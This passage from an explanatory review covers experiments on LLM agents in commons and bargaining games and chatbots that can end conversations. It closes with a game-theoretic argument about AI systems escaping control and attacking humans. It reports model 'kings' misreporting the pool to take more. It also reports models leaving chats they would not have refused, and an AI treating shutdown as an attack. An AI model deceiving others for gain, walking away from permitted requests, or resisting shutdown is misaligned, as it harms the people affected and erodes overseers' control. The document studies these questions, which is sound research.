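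When kings could misreport the pool, they did so in 108 of 115 rounds across the six models that Borah analysed in most detail. The instructions invited this by telling the king that its announcement did not have to be true. Most kings understated the pool, so the peasants left more in it. The games were not significantly shorter than with an ordinary king, but the king's average share of what the peasants left rose from 56% to 65%.

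### How far to trust these results

Borah replaced the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral names to check whether the agents were just acting out those roles. GPT-4o's pools still survived every time, and GPT-4o-mini's still collapsed every time. The models could also do the necessary arithmetic. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini always chose a sustainable amount to take, even though its pools collapsed in the first round of the king game.

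The instructions may have contributed to this short-sightedness. They included a formula for the agent's payoff "this month" and the number of months remaining, but no instruction to maximise the total. The layout of a prompt alone can change how often some models cooperate, so a sentence about the total might have saved some of these pools.

Five runs is a small sample, and it is effectively smaller for several models, which produced identical results in all five because Borah used the setting that makes a model's answers as predictable as possible. When GPT-4o's answers were more random, one of its five king games collapsed early. Every group also consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a greedy king from that of timid or grasping peasants.

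Newer models have since replaced all eleven, so GPT-4o's good record may be a poor guide to how its successors behave. The later GPT-5 did as well in the boss game, but its pools never survived in games with a king.

### Human kings

Borah took the rules from an experiment with people, *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011). Groups of four strangers played the equal, boss or king game for a single round, with the same payoff formula. In the 19 groups with a king and a common pool, kings took $18.16 on average.

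In the first round of the king game, GPT-4o's kings took an average of $17.40, the closest to the human figure. The averages were $12.60 for o3, $25.80 for GPT-5, $60 for Llama and $72.60 for GPT-4o-mini. (Borah also compares what the peasants left and gives $13.41 for people. This cannot be the whole remaining pool, since the kings took more than that. For the models, the corresponding figures match what each peasant left of its own $30 allowance.)

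GPT-4o is less similar to people than it looks. A human king had no later rounds to protect, so every extra dollar was pure gain, and most of the restraint must have come from something other than calculation. GPT-4o's king had eleven more rounds to play after the first, which gave it a selfish reason to hold back. Its last round is a better match for the human game, and there it took about $75. The kings that took $60 or more in round one also had that selfish reason to hold back, so they did worse than the comparison with people suggests.

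Cox and colleagues also tested a public goods version, in which each player began with $10 of their own and contributions to the fund tripled. A king could then take from what the peasants had contributed. The possible payoffs were the same as with the common pool, so a theory in which people care only about the final amounts predicts the same behaviour. Yet kings took only 63 cents on average, according to Borah. People seem far more willing to take from a common pool than from what others have visibly given up. Borah did not try this version on language models, so nobody knows whether the models make the same distinction.

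### Bargaining with something to fall back on

In bargaining, power often comes from being able to do without the other side, as Emerson's theory of power and dependence holds. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models use this source of power. Two copies of a model negotiated the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, and neither knew the other's limit.

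When neither side had an advantage, people usually settled near the midpoint of $230,000. The models' median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500. Shah and colleagues then made one side strong, with a good alternative and little time pressure, or weak, with a poor alternative and a lot of time pressure. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the models also had details of the house and its neighbourhood:

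| Situation | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4o mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235 | 225 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235 | 225 | 235 |
| Strong buyer | 230 | 235 | 225 | 235 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235 | 225 | 233.8 |

A strong seller should get more than a weak one, and a strong buyer should pay less than a weak one. Only GPT-4.1 mini's buyers behaved this way. Two models settled at the same price in all four situations, and o4-mini's sellers got more when they were weak.

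If an agent ignores its alternatives, giving it a better one will not improve its terms. But these were small models, and Shah and colleagues did not test people in the unequal situations, so how people would respond is unknown. The design also changed alternatives and time pressure together. Some of the models seemed to understand what an alternative is for. In the ordinary negotiations, o4-mini made up an alternative in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for people.

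Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, varied what a supplier knew about a purchaser's weakness. The supplier knew nothing about it, had a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry, knew for certain that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, or knew all this and the most the purchaser would pay. In one set of negotiations, the supplier's cost was 40 and the purchaser would pay at most 120. In the other, they were 70 and 150, so a deal was worth 80 to the pair in both sets.

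The supplier took its largest share of the gains when it knew the purchaser's limit, with 56% in one set and 68% in the other. Knowing that the purchaser had no alternative did not reliably increase the supplier's share, and in the second set the two rarely reached a deal when the supplier knew this. The supplier may have held out for more than the purchaser would accept, which left both with nothing. However, each condition had only three runs, so one or two failed negotiations could account for much of this pattern.

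### Skill, patience and bad deals

Some agents do badly even when both sides have the same alternatives. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had six models bargain with each other in three games. In an ultimatum game, the responder could bargain before accepting or refusing. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better as proposer than the other models, averaging 83.35 against GPT-4.1 mini. In another game, a seller valued an item at 40 and a buyer valued it at 60. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents in both roles, while GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both.

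The weaker models gained little from the responder's power to refuse, and first offers may be part of the reason. When two copies of the same model traded an item, the opening price largely predicted the final one, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A correlation of 1 would mean that a higher opening price always came with a higher final price.

The largest of these studies, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), suggests that stronger models don't simply take more. It covered 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity of goods and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

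When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers took on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, GPT-5.2 took 37.9% as the buyer, somewhat more than the 35.2% that the less capable GPT-5-mini took. But Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's most capable model in the study, kept only 27% as a seller against the other companies' best models.

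Each agent's patience mattered much more. The prompts told both agents how much each would lose from delay. With a patience of 0.9, for instance, a deal loses 10% of its value if it is struck one round later, and with 0.4 it loses 60%. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design could explain. Having to settle quickly is a form of dependence, so these models did respond to dependence when both sides knew it as an exact figure, whereas the small models in the house sale had to infer its consequences from a description.

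The agents could also refuse any contract, and they had instructions to refuse one that would lose them money. Yet in 19.2% of negotiations involving the least capable model from each company, one side accepted a loss when walking away would have cost it nothing. The rate was 0.6% for mid-level models and zero for the most capable ones. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check on profits for weaker models. The owner of such an agent may benefit more from a rule that rejects bad contracts than from a better alternative that the agent would not use.

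### What an exit would change

Of these experiments, only the house sales improved the weaker side's exit and measured the effect. Borah's peasants could protect themselves only by taking more. A peasant that takes $30 from a full pool is sure of at least $10 that round, whatever the king does. This is a kind of exit in the broad sense used by Clark and colleagues, since it denies the king some of the money, but it also drains the pool for the other peasants.

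Letting the peasants leave the game might not restrain the king either, because the king doesn't need them. Suppose the peasants take $12 each. The king can then take $24 and still let the pool refill, for a payoff of $23. If all three peasants left, the king could take $60 and still let the pool refill, for a payoff of $35, even if it received only a quarter of what remained. The peasants would escape, but their threat to leave would give the king no reason to take less. A better test would make the pool refill only in proportion to the number of peasants who stayed, or use the version in which the peasants' contributions create the fund.

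Liang and Xu's negotiations would suit such a test well, because neither side earns anything without the other. Liang and Xu set the value of walking away to zero to keep threats to leave out of the results. An experimenter could instead give the seller an alternative worth a third of the gains. This should change little for OpenAI's models, whose sellers already kept about 60% against copies of themselves, but Qwen3-Max should no longer accept 27%. If it still did, its owner would have to enforce the one-third minimum outside the model.

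## People and AI models that cannot walk away

Many artificial agents deal with people, who can usually stop whenever they like, for example by closing a chat window. The program generally has to keep answering, which puts it in the same position as the workshop under the amended bicycle contract. People may also treat a program worse than they would treat a person in that position.

### How people treat a machine that cooperates

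*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments on why people cooperate less with machines. People might expect machines to be selfish, or they might exploit machines that they expect to cooperate.

In one experiment, 403 people played a trust game. The first player could end the game, giving each player 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player could give each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Participants knew whether their partner was a person or an AI agent, and the agents cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

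Most second players expected the first player to cooperate, whether it was a person (79%) or an AI agent (83%). But when the first player had cooperated, 75% of second players cooperated in return with a person and only 34% did so with an AI agent.

The gap between cooperation with people and with AI agents was smaller when both players chose at the same time. In a prisoner's dilemma, 49% of participants cooperated with a person and 36% with an AI agent. The gap nearly disappeared in a game where defecting on a cooperative partner earned a player more than the partner but less than cooperating would have. People therefore seem to have wanted the extra money more than they wanted to outdo an AI agent.

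Neither the AI agents nor the human partners could retaliate or leave once they had cooperated, so the lack of an exit cannot explain why participants treated them differently. Guilt may explain some of it, since participants felt guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting AI agents. Guilt may therefore give some protection to a person who cannot leave, but it seems to protect an AI agent much less.

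This depends partly on the country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 604 of the earlier participants, all in the United States, with 600 people in Japan who played the same two games in 2021.

| Share who cooperated | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
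| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Neither gap in Japan was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate gap in the trust game. Most of the evidence that the two countries differ comes from that game. People who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average was 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

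All these games lasted a single round. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. With δ = 0.8, cooperation was easy to sustain in theory. People cooperated in 49% of rounds when they could not talk to the model and in 84% when they could chat with it once before each game.

When people could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with another person, though this gap faded with experience. The model mostly played Tit-for-Tat, so it could retaliate against a defection, unlike the AI agents in the trust game. Without chat, however, this ability was not enough to produce high cooperation. When cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first.

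### Exits for chatbots

Developers have given a few chatbots a way to leave conversations. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) describes two early cases. Microsoft's Bing Chat could end conversations, probably to avoid controversial output, and users complained that it did so too often. Auren, an app for personal growth built on the Claude models, lets the model block a user temporarily or permanently.

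In August 2025, Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models the ability to end some conversations in its consumer chat service. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), the company is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, but wants easy ways to reduce possible harm to them. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had shown a strong aversion to harmful tasks and "a pattern of apparent distress" when users pursued them. It also tended to end harmful conversations when simulations allowed it to.

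The model may end a chat only after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. It must not leave if someone may be in immediate danger. The threshold is high enough that a reporter's attempt to provoke an exit failed, according to The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*.

Anthropic later interviewed another model, Claude Mythos Preview, about its welfare. *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the model recommended making the exit available wherever Anthropic deploys it. But when interviewers asked directly, it usually preferred helping an abusive user over leaving the conversation.

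### When models leave

Ensign and colleagues tested how often models would "bail", or leave a conversation, if they could. They let models leave by using a command or writing a set phrase, or interrupted to ask whether they wanted to continue. When they replayed real conversations to three open models, the models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method.

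These figures are probably too high. The replayed conversations contained another model's replies, which raised the rate by up to four times in a separate test. About 22% of the exits under the interrupting question were false positives. After correcting for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimate a range of 0.06% to 7%.

Harmful requests and abuse led to many of the exits, but models also left after users corrected a model's mistake or insisted on playing the assistant. When asked directly, models could give very different answers depending on the order of the two options. A single exit is therefore weak evidence of a settled preference.

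Leaving and refusing are also separate behaviours. In up to 13% of the replayed conversations, models left even though they would not have refused the request. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, made two Qwen models refuse less but leave more. A model that is able to leave may therefore still do so after a user has disabled its refusals.

### Whether having an exit makes a model firmer

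People who can leave might stand up for themselves more. Mehta tested whether the same is true of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 208 conversations. In 96 of them, the model had a command for ending the chat. The users followed scripts of five to eight messages. Another copy of the model, which was not told whether the command had been available, scored each conversation for qualities such as appeasement.

| What the scripted user does | Chats the model ended | Change in appeasement when an exit was available (1–5 scale) |
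|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to end the chat | 12 of 12 | −0.25 |
| Keeps requesting harmful material | 8 of 16 | +0.44 |
| Sends pointless messages | 2 of 8 | +0.38 |
| Is rude but wants help with a task | 2 of 12 | −0.14 |
| Insults the model | 0 of 16 | +0.47 |
| Claims authority over the model | 0 of 12 | 0.00 |
| Pleads emotional dependence | 0 of 12 | +0.25 |
| Is in serious distress | 0 of 8 | −0.13 |

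The model never left over insults alone, and it became more conciliatory towards abusive users when it could leave. Only the increases for insults and harmful requests were statistically distinguishable from zero, and there was no clear change overall.

The exit may not have caused even those two increases. The paragraph added to the prompt to describe it called leaving a last resort, and Mehta suggests that this wording could have made the model reluctant to escalate. A control prompt with a similar paragraph but no working exit would separate the effect of the exit from the effect of the wording.

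The experiment could not test whether an exit makes users behave better, because the scripted users sent the same messages whatever the model did.

### Why the exit gives little bargaining power

Leaving gives a party power only over those who depend on it. A user loses very little when Claude ends a chat, because they can immediately open a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. This is easier than defect-and-run in a marketplace of strangers, because the user returns to the same cooperative partner, which may know nothing about the previous chat.

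Suppose that, as under the common payoffs, a user gets 5 in a round by mistreating the model before it leaves, and 3 by behaving well. If a new chat is available at once, mistreatment pays every time. A temporary block like Auren's could change this. If the user must wait k rounds after each exit, and gets z a round elsewhere in the meantime, mistreatment averages (5 + kz)/(k + 1). Behaving well is better when

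k > 2/(3 − z).

A one-round block would be enough to make a user with nothing else to do behave. If another chatbot is worth 2 a round to the user, the block must last at least three rounds, and if it is worth 2.5, at least five. If the other chatbot is just as good, no block is long enough. A user with a second account would also be able to get around the block.

Anthropic's exit may still serve its stated purpose, since it ends that exchange. But it does not let the model leave Anthropic, which decides when the model may use the exit and could remove it. The model is much like Pettit's worker, who speaks freely only because the employer allows it.

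### Rights that would let an AI refuse

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider the relationship between AI systems and their owners. They focus on future systems of roughly human ability that can plan strategically and have some goals their makers did not intend. These systems might escape human control, but fighting humanity would be risky for them.

Under present law, an AI system is property. Its owner may delete or retrain it, and it has no right to make contracts, keep what it earns or refuse work. Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as two players who can each attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to permanently disempower the other side, and humans shutting the AI down counts as one.

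The game is a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs multiplied by 1,000, in which attacking takes the place of defecting. In an ordinary repeated game, the threat of retaliation could keep both sides cooperating, but a successful attack leaves nobody to retaliate. Legal penalties would not deter the AI either, because it already expects its owner to shut it down.

In one version of the model, a right not to be deleted does not protect an AI from stable exploitation. The AI gets 1,500 for obeying while humans exploit it, and humans get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so neither side gains by changing its behavior. If humans did leave the AI alone, it would gain by attacking them.

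Salib and Goldstein think this arrangement is too fragile to rely on. It must give the AI more than 1,000 and leave humans more than 3,000, which is impossible if a lone attack is worth less than 4,000. Humans also lose by honouring the right, so an AI may doubt that they will keep doing so.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then agree to design a vaccine in return for computing power. A court could enforce the deal, and property rights would let the AI keep the computing power. They argue that without protection from deliberate destruction, the offers an AI received would resemble threats. Together these rights would let an AI reject a bad offer and work for someone else, and the customer it turned down would lose something of value.

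Contracts help in this model because both sides gain from each trade and can trade again. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 gained from a successful attack. Courts could enforce each small trade, but not a promise never to attack, because they might not survive the attack.

This calculation ignores the chance that trade will end. More trades can make up for discounting later payoffs only up to a point, although Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just require more of them. If trade continues after each round with probability δ, all future trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. More valuable trades would lower this threshold. The model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000, although an attacker would have more to seize as trade made both sides richer.

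Rights would make peace possible but would not guarantee it. Even if trade is valuable enough to sustain peace, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too.

### Objections and replies

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade between people and AIs can benefit both sides even if AIs eventually do every job better than people. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might need half an hour to do her own taxes, which would cost her $500 in lost work. She would save money by paying a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for something more valuable.

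Whether an AI does better to trade with people or to seize resources may depend on what it is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. An AI short of energy might do better to seize the supply than to trade with people who consume it.

Another objection is that rights would be hard to withdraw if they turned out to be a mistake. Salib and Goldstein expect people to override those rights after a frightening attack. They also recommend granting rights early, while humans could still dominate the systems, because giving up that advantage would be believable evidence of peaceful intentions. These replies are in some tension, because rights that people can easily override offer less reassurance. The tension would be smaller if an AI could count on losing its rights only for its own attack, not another system's.

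Perhaps the most serious objection is that rights would let AIs gather the money and influence they need to take over. Salib and Goldstein would impose duties along with the rights, such as a ban on improving their own abilities without human oversight. An AI with property would have something to lose by breaking these rules. Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving AIs broad rights to privacy or to copy themselves.

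Salib and Goldstein add that conflict with such systems is almost certain without rights, so at worst the rights would delay it, though a later conflict could be more destructive. This reply depends on the original situation being a prisoner's dilemma. They acknowledge that it could instead be an assurance game, in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects the other to keep it. In that case, peace might be possible without these rights, and granting them could strengthen an AI that would not otherwise have attacked.
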